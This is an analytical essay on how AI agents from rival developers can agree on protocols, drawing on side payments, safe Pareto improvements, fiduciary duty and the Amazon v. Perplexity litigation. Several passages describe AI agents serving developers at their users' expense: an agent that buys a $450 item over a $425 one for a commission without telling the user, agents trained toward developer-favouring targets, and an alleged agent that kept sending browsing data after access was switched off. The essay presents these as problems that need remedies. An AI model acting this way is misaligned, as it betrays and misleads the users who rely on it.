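An outsider can sometimes steer the parties to a scheme without spending anything, as with the mediator's uncollected bonus in the dispute over communication formats. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first published in 2003) proves that the least an outsider must pay to make an outcome every player's best choice is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from that outcome alone. In the disk-space game, getting both programmers to open their space costs 2, because each could gain 1 by closing. Any Nash equilibrium, including X, Y and Z, costs nothing. To get X, the outsider can promise A a payment of 6 for playing X when B plays Y, and 2 for playing X when B plays Z. It promises B 4 for playing X when A plays Y, and 5 for playing X when A plays Z. Both then play X and collect nothing.

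These promises prevent a mismatch, but they don't compensate B, who still gets only 1. To make X as good as Y for B, the outsider would have to pay B 3 in every dealing. Even promises that cost the outsider nothing work only if it can see what each agent played and both sides trust it to pay. If one agent made a mistake, the outsider could owe up to 6.

### Offers that cancel each other

A and B could make such promises themselves, but each could then use them to get the scheme it prefers. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied players who make binding offers to pay each other depending on how they play. They found that the outcome isn't always efficient, even when everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

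Suppose A promises to pay B slightly more than 4 if B plays X while A plays Y, and slightly more than 5 if B plays X while A plays Z. X is then B's best choice whatever A does. A plays X as well, pays nothing and gets 10. B can use the same kind of promise to make Z the best choice for A, which gives B 5 without paying anything.

Suppose A and B make simultaneous offers that lead to X and an equal split. A could have received 10 instead of 5.5 by offering to return anything B pays and adding the free promises that make B play X. For neither player to gain by changing their offer, A would need at least 10 and B at least 5, but the total is only 11, so no fixed pair of simultaneous offers is stable. Two-player games are especially prone to this problem because either player can cancel everything the other offers. With three players, any two can promise each other payments that the third can't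 cancel.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that having two players take turns making offers is more efficient, in one technical sense, than having them make offers simultaneously. A and B could also write a single contract that binds neither until both have signed, but they would still have to agree on the payment.

### The coco value: a rule for setting the payment

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2013, proposed a formula for the payment. They recommend its result as a focal point among the many equilibria that folk theorems allow. Their *coco value* (short for cooperative-competitive) splits a two-player game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they are opposed. For A and B, the calculation has four steps:

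1. Take the largest total, 11, and give each side half, 5.5.
2. For every pair of choices, work out half of A's lead over B. This is 4.5 if both play X, 1 if both play Y, −1.5 if both play Z, and 0 if they mismatch.
3. Treat these numbers as a separate game in which A wants a high number and B a low one. A can guarantee at least 0 by playing X, and B can hold A to 0 by playing Z, so this game is worth 0.
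4. Add that result to A's half and subtract it from B's. The coco value is (5.5, 5.5), so they play X and A pays 4.5.

The adjustment matters more in Kalai and Kalai's own example, in which two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, with demand for 40 hot dogs, and a beach, with demand for 100. If they choose the same place, they split its demand. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. Their combined earnings are highest, at $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. An equal split would give each $120. But if each cared only about finishing ahead, both would go to the beach and the second would lead by $50. The adjustment shifts half of that lead, $25, from the first seller to the second, so the first gets $95 and the second gets $145. The first seller earns $40 at the airport, so the second pays it $55.

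Kalai and Kalai proved that the coco value is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. Among other things, the axioms require that the players reach the largest total payoff, that a player not benefit from losing an option or having less information, and that adding a constant to a player's payoffs raise that player's value by the same amount. They also require that a player who earns more than the other under every joint plan receive at least as much as the other.

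The information axiom gives a party a reason to share what it knows. In a second version of the example, demand at the beach is 200 on a sunny day and zero on a cloudy one, and the two are equally likely. If neither seller knows the weather, the coco value is still (95, 145). If the first seller knows it, the value is (115, 145), so the informed seller keeps all $20 that its information adds. However, the sellers must be able to verify the information afterwards, so Kalai and Kalai's method covers facts like weather and market conditions, but not someone's private enjoyment of a work of art. AI developers could perhaps audit the revenue from a protocol, but would find it harder to audit user satisfaction.

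The formula bases the baseline on how well each side could do against the other, which makes threats valuable. If A can get 4 alone whenever the agents mismatch, the value becomes (7.5, 3.5) and the payment falls from 4.5 to 2.5. If A instead has the earlier threat to cut B off from a data service, the payment falls to 3.5. The formula also does not account for any scheme the agents already use, so A would still reject the formula if it could keep Y by refusing.

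The coco value requires that there be only two players and that money be worth the same to both. The competitive part has a clear value for two players but not for three or more. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the approach to larger groups.

### Money, licences, computing power and votes

Developers need not pay each other in cash. Katz and Shapiro mention licensing fees and compensation for the expense of becoming compatible as possible side payments. Cash is the easiest to divide and value, but Katz and Shapiro warn that a charge on every unit sold can act like a hidden cartel, because it leads firms to sell less. If A paid B a fee on every deal, A might raise prices for users or make fewer deals, so a fixed sum would be safer.

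A royalty-free licence can be cheaper than cash because the giver may lose less than the receiver gains. Suppose the default is Y and A owns a patent. A licence to it would be worth 3.5 to B and cost A only 1 in lost fees. Granting it in return for B's agreement to X would leave A with 9 and B with 4.5, a total of 13.5. This works only if B needs the patent. A could also have sold the licence separately, in which case the benefit doesn't depend on X. Licences also favour companies with something to trade, which many of the academic authors on Simcoe's internet committees lack.

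Computing power and access to a model are also worth different amounts to different developers. A laboratory with idle chips can supply them cheaply to a rival that is short of them. A can also provide either one in instalments and stop if B abandons X. This protects A, but if B comes to depend on A's chips, A gains a new threat for the next negotiation, much like the data service. B might therefore prefer a smaller payment in cash.

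A share in governance gives B influence over later standards instead of a payment now. Suppose B accepts X today in return for the right to strike one scheme before A chooses the next standard from a similar list. B would strike the next X, and the agents would then use Y. B would get 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3, while A would lose 4. A could have given B the same benefit with 3 in cash. If payments are still possible next time, B can sell the right back to A for between 3 and 4, but the two sides will have to bargain over the price again.

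## Agreements that make everyone better off without settling the split

Fair compensation to B for adopting X depends on what would have happened without a deal, and the two developers may never agree about that. They can avoid the question with a *safe Pareto improvement*, which is a change to the game that leaves every party at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it.

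*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or give way, and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both commissions raise one. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries can't predict what their commissions will do, so they can't tell which fixed division of the desert would be better for both than leaving the decision to the commissions.

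They can still agree to instruct their commissions not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, so they should demand or give way exactly when they otherwise would have. Where they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute. Without the second instruction, demanding the desert would carry no risk, and both might do it more often.

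The argument assumes that removing an option that is always worse than another doesn't change how the commissions play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of each side's payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, show that such assumptions can also help a third party choose between two games without predicting the outcome of either.

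The second assumption suits software that computes its move from the payoffs. People don't always satisfy it. Larger payoffs alone helped some of Parravano and Poulsen's players coordinate.

### Playing a token game first

It is hard to prove that an agent really treats a harmless clash as a war, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use promises that a court or the other side can check afterwards. The players first promise what they will really do after each combination of announced moves. They then play a *token game*, in which they announce moves that have no effect apart from those promises.

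*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to this method. Its first example is a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve, and player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede by default. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the players can share through payments.

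| Announced moves | Original payoffs | What the players really do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | (−2, −2) |
| 1 dares, 2 swerves | (5, 1) | 2 concedes, 1 pays 3 | (5, 3) |
| 1 swerves, 2 dares | (1, 5) | 2 concedes, 1 pays 5 | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | 2 concedes, 1 pays 4 | (4, 4) |

The token game changes each original payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5, which moves it halfway towards 5, the most either player could get by default. If each player is sure that it will dare and the other will swerve, both expect 5, and no single plan can give them both that much because the largest total is 8. Both can still accept the token game, because a player who is right about the outcome still gets 5 and one who is wrong gets more than it would have by default.

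The formula also preserves the incentives. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each dares with probability 1/6 in both games, so they clash as often as before, but each clash harms them much less.

### What A and B could gain

A and B's original game has no such improvement without payments. X, Y and Z are all efficient, so the new game would have to leave their payoffs unchanged. If a formula that only rescales payoffs and adds a constant leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged, so a mismatch would still give (0, 0).

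Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider letting players promise to destroy some of their own payoff, which they call burning. Burning can make an improvement possible because it lets the players reach the exact payoffs that preserve the game's structure. It doesn't help A and B, who have more than one efficient outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that when a two-player game has no token-game improvement without burning, burning can strictly benefit only one player.

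Payments help A and B a little. Only X's payoffs must stay fixed, because X alone has the largest total. A's payoff can then follow the formula 0.75*v* + 2.5, where *v* is A's original payoff. This raises it from 6 to 7 under Y, from 2 to 4 under Z and from 0 to 2.5 after a mismatch. For example, if they announce Y, they actually play X and A pays B 3, which leaves A with 7 and B with 4.

B's payoffs can't change. B gets 1 under X, which lies between the 0 from a mismatch and the 4 or 5 from the other schemes, so any formula that kept the 1 fixed and raised the higher payoffs would lower the 0. A can't offer B a fixed fee for taking part either, because A would then be worse off whenever they would have used X anyway. B is therefore indifferent to playing the token game.

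### Selling the losses to an outsider

An outside investor can make both sides better off. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, the players always take the action with the largest total and hand over whatever exceeds the payoffs they would otherwise have had. They sell the right to that excess in advance. For A and B, the scheme has four steps:

1. They promise to play X whatever they announce, which produces 11.
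2. They promise to pay the excess to whoever holds a security. It pays 0 if they announce X, 1 for Y, 4 for Z and 11 for a mismatch.
3. They sell the security to an outsider and split the price equally.
4. They play the token game and make payments so that each ends up with its original payoff plus half the price.

If the outsider expects A and B to choose at random in the equilibrium that gives them about 1.3 and 0.7, the security is worth about 9. A and B then each gain 4.5 in every outcome, so their average payoffs rise to about 5.8 and 5.2, for a total of 11. If the outsider expects them to always match, with X, Y and Z equally likely, the security is worth only about 1.7.

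A and B receive a fixed sum and pay out when their bargaining goes badly, which is the reverse of buying insurance. The outsider is making a bet and can lose money. Only the outsider needs to estimate how A and B will play.

Three conditions must hold for the sale not to affect how A and B play. They must make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making failure more likely. The outsider must have no influence over them, since it would earn 11 from a mismatch. And neither A nor B may infer anything about the other's strategy from the price, which an escrow account can keep hidden until they have played. The scheme also assumes that everyone can pay, including A and B, who would owe 10 and 1 respectively after a mismatch.

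If no outsider will estimate the odds, two separate groups of players can swap their securities instead. Each group then gains whenever the other wastes part of the total it could have achieved.

### How often improvements exist

To find out how common these improvements are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, drawing every payoff uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They compared three types of agreement, with and without payments. The first is a fixed plan that is at least as good for both players as anything they might have done by default. The second changes the agents' instructions, as in the desert story, and the third is a token game.

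| Type of agreement | Games with an improvement, without payments | With payments | Gain kept under the other player's favourite, without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 7.5% | 10.1% | 14% | 10% |
| Changed instructions | 6.4% | 12.1% | 46% | 7% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 46.3% | 15% | 9% |

Payments made token-game improvements about five times as common and raised the average gain in total payoff from 0.046 to 0.151. Burning raised the share of games with an improvement only from 9.0 to 10.6 per cent. In 71 per cent of the games where payments made a token-game improvement possible, only one player could gain, as in A and B's game.

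The last two columns cover games in which both players could gain but preferred different improvements. They show how much of its largest possible gain a player would keep, on average, if the other player's favourite were adopted. Payments lowered that share for all three types, because they let the players transfer gains to each other. They also made such disagreements more common, raising them from 3.2 to 8.4 per cent of token games. A method that avoids one dispute about division can therefore start another, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the *selection problem*.

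These figures are a rough guide at best. Commercial games don't have random payoffs, and the researchers measured gains as if all the outcomes left after removing bad options were equally likely. They also assumed that the players knew what each improvement was worth to the other, which real players could misstate.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial answer to the selection problem. In their model, each player submits a program without consulting the other and picks the one it expects to pay best. A *renegotiating program* contains an ordinary program as its default and works as follows:

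1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, compare the improvements that the two programs propose.
4. If the proposals match, carry them out. Otherwise, accept the default outcome.

Suppose A's program demands X by default and B's demands Z. If both programs propose Y as the replacement for a mismatch, they get (6, 4). If they propose X and Z again, the mismatch remains.

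DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list many acceptable replacements, with the list depending on the other program. After a mismatch, A's program would add every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 2. B's would add every outcome that gives A exactly 2 and B at least 1. The only payoff pair common to both sets of additions is (2, 1). The agents could reach it by using X and Z each a sixth of the time and making no deal otherwise.

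A can safely offer this fallback because it gives B only what B would have got by accepting X, so B gains nothing by refusing X. If A's program also accepted Y after a mismatch, B could refuse X and get 4.

In general, the method guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. The proof requires each player to be certain of two things about the programs it might meet. First, when they don't reach a renegotiated deal with its program, they treat that program as they would treat its default. Second, they don't respond to the added fallbacks by becoming tougher, and at most add some of the same outcomes to their own lists. Under these beliefs, a player never expects to lose by adding the fallbacks.

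In a later research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research group where DiGiovanni and his co-authors did this work, warns that a program might set its demands using a crude signal, such as whether the other program renegotiates at all. Another problem is that the published algorithm offers the fallback to any program that uses the same procedure, however aggressive that program is, so the other side has little to lose by demanding more. The group expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but it has not yet confirmed this formally.

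Even if the guarantee holds, it leaves most of A and B's surplus unallocated. The guaranteed payoffs add up to 3, whereas the three schemes produce between 7 and 11. Every division on the frontier from X to Z meets the guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't narrow the choice among them any more than the folk theorem does. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players with conflicting interests can hold beliefs under which they never get more than the guaranteed payoffs, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

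### What happens to the stakes

The token game with payments reduces A's distributional stakes, the gap between its payoffs under X and Z, from 8 to 6, and reduces the loss from a mismatch in the same proportion. A now gains 3 by committing to X if B hasn't committed to Z and loses 1.5 if B has. A should therefore still commit whenever the chance that B has committed to Z is below two thirds, as in the original game. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this an important advantage, because an agreement that leaves demands unchanged doesn't make conflict more likely or either side easier to exploit.

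The (2, 1) fallback is riskier because it improves only the mismatched outcomes. If B has committed to Z, A now gets 2 whether it insists on X or gives way. If A has committed to X, B gets 1 either way. Neither loses anything by insisting on its favourite, so two developers who would have settled on Y might end up with (2, 1) instead of (6, 4). The fallback is safe only if it doesn't change what the developers demand.

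The research agenda considers two tests for this. The weaker test requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The stronger test also requires those demands to match what the agent would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. For example, an agent that always demands 60 per cent passes the first test. It fails the second if its developer would have chosen 50 per cent without the prospect of a fallback. Readable code can help with the first test, but it doesn't reveal what the developer would have chosen in other circumstances.

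Keeping demands unchanged also preserves any unfairness in them. Suppose A always insists on X, and B accepts it in three quarters of dealings and holds out for Z in the rest. The table compares the three agreements, assuming the outsider pays what the security is worth on average.

| Agreement | Payoffs when B accepts X | Payoffs after a mismatch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 1) | (0, 0) | (7.5, 0.75) |
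| Token game with payments | (10, 1) | (2.5, 0) | (8.1, 0.75) |
| Sale to an outsider | (11.4, 2.4) | (1.4, 1.4) | (8.9, 2.1) |
| Renegotiation to the guarantee | (10, 1) | (2, 1) | (8, 1) |

A takes about 91 per cent of the total without an agreement and between 81 and 92 per cent with one. B does best from the sale, mainly because the two sides split the price equally, a choice that A could contest.

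An improvement can also affect how the next negotiation divides the gains. Suppose A and B later agree to use X every time and split the extra gain equally through a side payment. If they started from no agreement, A would get about 8.9 and B about 2.1. If they started from the token game, A would get about 9.2 and B about 1.8, because the token game improves A's fallback but not B's. B would therefore end up about 0.3 worse off by accepting the token game first, even though the game itself does not hurt B.

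## When developers and users want different protocols

These agreements all treat A as a single party, but A's payoff goes partly to a developer and partly to a user. Suppose that under X the developer keeps 7 of A's 10 and the user gets 3, while under Y the developer keeps 1 of A's 6 and the user gets 5. Leaving Z aside, the payoffs are:

| Scheme | A's developer | A's user | Side B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
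| X | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The developer wants X, but A's user and side B both want Y, so A's user now agrees with side B instead of with the developer. The developer gets X because it chooses the protocol its agent follows. The other two can't pay it enough to choose Y, since they would gain only 5 between them and the developer would lose 6.

Some of the earlier remedies can leave A's user worse off once A's payoff is divided between developer and user. A payment of 3.5 from A to B made the switch from Y to X worthwhile for both sides. If A's developer makes that payment from its payoff of 7, the developer ends up with 3.5 instead of 1 and B gets 4.5 instead of 4, but A's user drops from 5 to 3. In the token game with payments, if the agents announce Y but play X, A's total rises from 6 to 7, but the user again gets only 3. Both changes are safe for side A as a whole,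 but they are safe for A's user only if the developer passes on at least 2 of its gain.

What a fairness rule chooses depends on whose payoffs the developer enters. Suppose X and Y are the only schemes. If A's program uses the developer's and user's combined payoffs, 10 from X and 6 from Y, Nash's rule picks Y. If it uses only the developer's payoffs, 7 from X and 1 from Y, the rule picks X seven times in twelve, and the user averages about 3.8 instead of 5. B can read these numbers in the code but can't tell from them that the developer left the user out.

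### How a protocol earns money for its developer

A commission is the simplest reason for a developer to prefer a scheme its user would not choose. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. If the commission is $10, the seller keeps $440 and the user overpays by $25. Here the developer and the other side both gain at the user's expense, whereas in the choice between X and Y the other side was the user's ally.

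A shopping site that shows paid listings has a stake in how people buy as well as what they pay. It earns money when customers see those listings, and loses that income when an outside agent goes straight to a product. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, Perplexity said that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

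A shopping site can avoid the loss by supplying the agent itself. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) discusses Amazon's agent, Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products using a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. The agent includes an older feature that buys from other shops' websites within the Amazon app. Amazon benefits because customers stay in the app and it can collect data even on purchases from its competitors. *Designing Loyalty* notes that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products, profits and advertisers against the alternatives. Amazon therefore has a conflict of interest, but this doesn't show that the agent has steered anyone.

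Data can be valuable to a developer even when the user buys nothing. An agent with access to someone's messages, accounts and calendar can infer financial distress or illness that the person never disclosed, and can learn how much they are willing to pay. A protocol that shares this information may speed up a deal but weaken the user's bargaining position in the next one. This conflict between developer and user also arises with independent agents. In November 2026, two Californians filed a proposed class action against Perplexity over its web browser, Comet. They allege that after they switched off access to their browsing history, Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited. No court has ruled on the claims, and the complaint does not establish that the data was used for advertising, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users'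 Website Visits*.

An agent becomes harder to leave the longer people use it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) describes how users come to depend on a developer as they share information, accumulate a conversational history and personalise the system. Suppose a rival's agent follows Y and would bring A's user 2 more per dealing, but switching would take time and effort that the user values at 10. The user gains from switching only if they expect more than five dealings. The developer can therefore keep using X without losing users who expect fewer.

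A developer that serves both the buyer and the seller has a different incentive. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for an item that the seller would part with for $400, and the developer takes a flat $10 if they agree. It gets the same $10 whether the price is $415 or $485, so it has a stake in the deal going through but not in either user's share. This can help both users, because the developer earns nothing from a standoff and so has a reason to end it. But the quickest way to end a standoff may be to make the less stubborn agent give in. If the fee is a percentage of the price, the developer also gains from a high price, so its interests are closer to the seller's. A developer that ran both A's and B's agents and took a tenth of the total would get 1.1 from X and 1 from Y, so it would choose X even though X is worse for B.

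### Delegation through contracts that others can read

In 1991, the economists Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that delegation can help people cooperate if each side can read the contract the other has given its agent. A suitable contract pays the agent a fee only if its principal's payoff reaches a target. In the disk-space game, suppose each programmer hires an agent and sets a target of 3. If both agents open the space, both collect their fees. An agent that closed its space would earn its principal 4, but its own fee would not rise, so it has no reason to cheat. If one programmer instead hires an agent that always closes, the other agent can't reach its target and loses nothing by closing too, so the programmer who switched gets 1 instead of 3.

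In that model, the principal writes the contract. With a commercial AI agent, the developer writes the equivalent through training, instructions and code, and the user may be unable to read or change it. The developer can therefore give the agent a target that serves the developer rather than the user. If A's agent rejects any outcome that gives its developer less than 7, and B can see this, B does best to accept X. The commitment works as the theory predicts, but A's user gets 3.

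Sourbut, Hammond and Wood separate two ways in which delegation can fail: agents may pursue something other than what their principals want, or they may fail to cooperate with each other. They treat users as the principals and measure the users' loss as the gap between the largest total payoff the users could have had and the total they actually get. They prove an upper limit on this loss, made up of three terms:

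1. How far the agents fall short of the best joint result by the agents' own goals.
2. How far each agent's goals differ from its user's.
3. How far the agents' way of cooperating gives some users more weight than others.

Any of the three can be large while the others are zero. Perfectly cooperative agents that share their users' goals will always reach an outcome that is efficient for the users, but it may not have the largest total. Getting the largest total also requires the right weights, and choosing them again raises the problem of how to divide the surplus.

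The running example shows the effect of the second term alone. Suppose side B passes its whole payoff to its user, and A's agent has its developer's goals. X is then efficient for the agents, because any change would make A's developer worse off. But both users would be better off under Y, where they get 5 and 4 instead of 3 and 1, raising their total from 4 to 9. An evaluation that checked only whether the agents reached an efficient deal would count X as a success.

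Sourbut and colleagues tested their limit on users' losses in simulated games, and the worst losses came close to it. Their model assumes that each agent has exactly one principal and that principals don't act for themselves, so it doesn't cover a company that runs the agents on both sides. It also doesn't explain why an agent's goals might differ from its user's. Possible reasons include commissions and advertising.

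### Whose instructions the agent follows

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules generally give the instructions of a business that builds on their models priority over its users' wishes. So a business's instruction to follow X would normally outrank a user's preference for Y, unless the instruction broke another of the AI company's rules, such as Anthropic's protections for users.

General standards of good behaviour may not prevent this. Riedl and Desai observe that AI companies have largely settled on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the aims for their models. In the $450 purchase, the agent bought what the user asked for within the budget, and it may have said nothing false or dangerous. A human agent who did the same would still have broken the legal duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act only for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai propose adding loyalty to what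 developers mean by honesty and harmlessness.

Whoever writes a model's instructions can make it act as an adviser or a seller, but it is less clear how much commercial instructions change its advice. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on the same five invented shopping scenarios under two sets of instructions. The model proposed a concrete next step in all five scenarios as a sales representative and in two as a general assistant. It made a clear and correct product choice in three of the five under both sets of instructions, and it sometimes made offers that its instructions didn't support.

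This is weak evidence because Tannenbaum ran each scenario only once and his company has a commercial interest in how AI models present brands. He also examined 56 older conversations in which people explicitly asked about buying something. The models used recommending language in 24 of them and never used phrases such as "add to cart". That fits his view that general assistants behave more like advisers than sellers, but he counted phrases instead of measuring what users paid, and he didn't test recommendations that a seller had sponsored.

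### What the commerce protocols require

Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the main shared protocols do not require agents to put their users first, although such protocols could. They examine the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to outside data and tools, and two protocols that let agents communicate with each other, Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. These protocols specify how to connect, but they impose no duty of loyalty and do not limit the commercial use of data that agents collect. In the Model Context Protocol, even authorisation, the check on what an agent may access, is optional.

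Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that whatever a protocol allows by default becomes normal practice. They compare this with early smartphones, which left users' data largely unprotected from app makers. Apple and Google restricted apps' access only after several years, a series of privacy scandals and action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. By then, companies had built businesses on harvesting the data.

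Shops have their own terms for AI agents. In *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, Rinehart (2026) finds three approaches. eBay bans agents that buy for people. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, allows them if a human reviews the purchase, and directs developers to use its checkout. Google and other AI companies are writing protocols that agents and shops can share.

Shopify's review lets a user reject the $450 item but does not show them the one at $425. Google developed its Universal Commerce Protocol with partners including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, all of which sell goods or serve sellers. The protocol may still be good for buyers, since shops also lose if customers distrust the agents. But no member of such a group has an obvious reason to sponsor a rule that would cost both developers and shops money.

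### Amazon v. Perplexity

Users might protect themselves by choosing their own agents, if shops will deal with those agents. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is testing whether shops can refuse. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to click. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

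The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August 2026. As Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains, the case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. The court decided that the user does, because the user's browser communicates with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

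The ruling does not give users a broad right to bring their own agents. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court limited its decision to the facts before it, and shops may still be able to rely on their terms of service and technical barriers.

Amazon soon used both. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rest on contract law instead of hacking law. On 1 December, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal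 Bid*. A shop that can block outside agents controls which protocols its customers can use.

Rinehart describes a proposal by Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas that would go further and give users a right to deploy agents. The agent would have to meet four conditions:

- It works through the user's own browser and login.
- It acts only at the user's direction.
- It identifies itself as an AI agent acting for that user.
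- It collects no more data than the transaction needs.

People can already hire a human shopper or travel agent, so the proposal extends a familiar right. Rinehart objects that it would override private contracts and make companies rebuild their systems before anyone has settled on a standard. Software agents also differ from human shoppers because one user can run many copies at once, and each can shop faster than a person.

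Choosing an agent doesn't guarantee that it will act in the user's interest, either. The four conditions would let a user switch away from a shop's own agent, but the new agent's developer might still take commissions. An agent that buys only at the user's direction could still make the $450 purchase.

### A duty of loyalty

The law already deals with this problem for human agents. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full amount and keeps the difference. The duty of loyalty forbids this even if the principal never thought to prohibit it. Such a duty suits AI agents because users can't foresee every way an agent might favour someone else.

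Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to treat the developers of consumer agents, and the companies that deploy them, as *fiduciaries*, people or firms legally required to put someone else's interests first. They consider this most important in areas such as finance and health. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 and that is still a discussion draft, would prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. In the running example, that would seem to rule out choosing X over Y.

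Lange argues that many developers already have such obligations, at least morally. A developer that designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user invites the user to rely on it, and so accepts duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. It can break these duties even if no user is harmed. If it has a conflict of interest, it must eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. A general assistant that someone uses for months would meet Lange's test. A tool for a single session meets it less clearly, so the developer of a booking agent that a traveller uses once might not owe these duties.

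The idea has critics. Lange notes the long dispute over an earlier proposal to treat online services as fiduciaries for their users' information. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to it in 2019, partly because a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from the conduct the new duty would forbid.

A developer that is loyal to its users must also cover its costs. Suppose each dealing costs A's developer 2 to run. After that cost, the developer makes 5 under X but loses 1 under Y, so a duty to use Y might end the service. The developer could instead charge the user 1.5, which would leave the developer with 0.5 and the user with 3.5, still more than the 3 the user gets under X. But a rival offering a free agent that uses X would look cheaper, because its users can't see how much they lose under X.

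A duty of loyalty to users does not determine how the users split the surplus. Even if both agents are perfectly loyal, A's may insist on Y and B's on Z, leaving both users with nothing. The duty is hardest to apply when one developer serves both users, since a $1 change in the price helps one and hurts the other. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

### Disclosure

A milder remedy is to require developers to disclose their conflicts of interest, which has some precedent in US law. Under the FTC's guidelines, people who endorse a product should disclose connections that could affect how much weight others give the endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should apply to agents in theory, but they don't know whether regulators will enforce them.

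They also doubt that disclosure would be enough. People need time, attention and skill to evaluate a disclosure, and a reasonable alternative if they dislike what they learn. Someone who delegates a purchase may never see the options the agent rejected. A user who read a notice such as "we may receive commission from some sellers" would still not know about the $425 offer.

Requiring the agent to report the cheapest suitable offer it rejected would be more useful. The user could then see that the agent's choice cost $25 more, and another program could check thousands of such reports for a pattern. However, the developer decides which sellers the agent contacts, and the report would leave out cheaper offers from sellers the agent never contacted.

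### When competition protects users

A user who can't find a loyal agent might do almost as well by consulting several disloyal ones. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove when this works. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals, plus or minus a constant, comes close to the user's goal, even if no single provider's goal does. Mathematically, the user's goal must lie near the *convex hull* of the providers' goals.

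Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose two companies each make one drug, and each company's model values a prescription at its benefit to the patient, plus 2 if the company makes the drug. Averaging the two models adds 1 to the value of each drug, so the biases cancel out and the drugs are ranked as the doctor would rank them.

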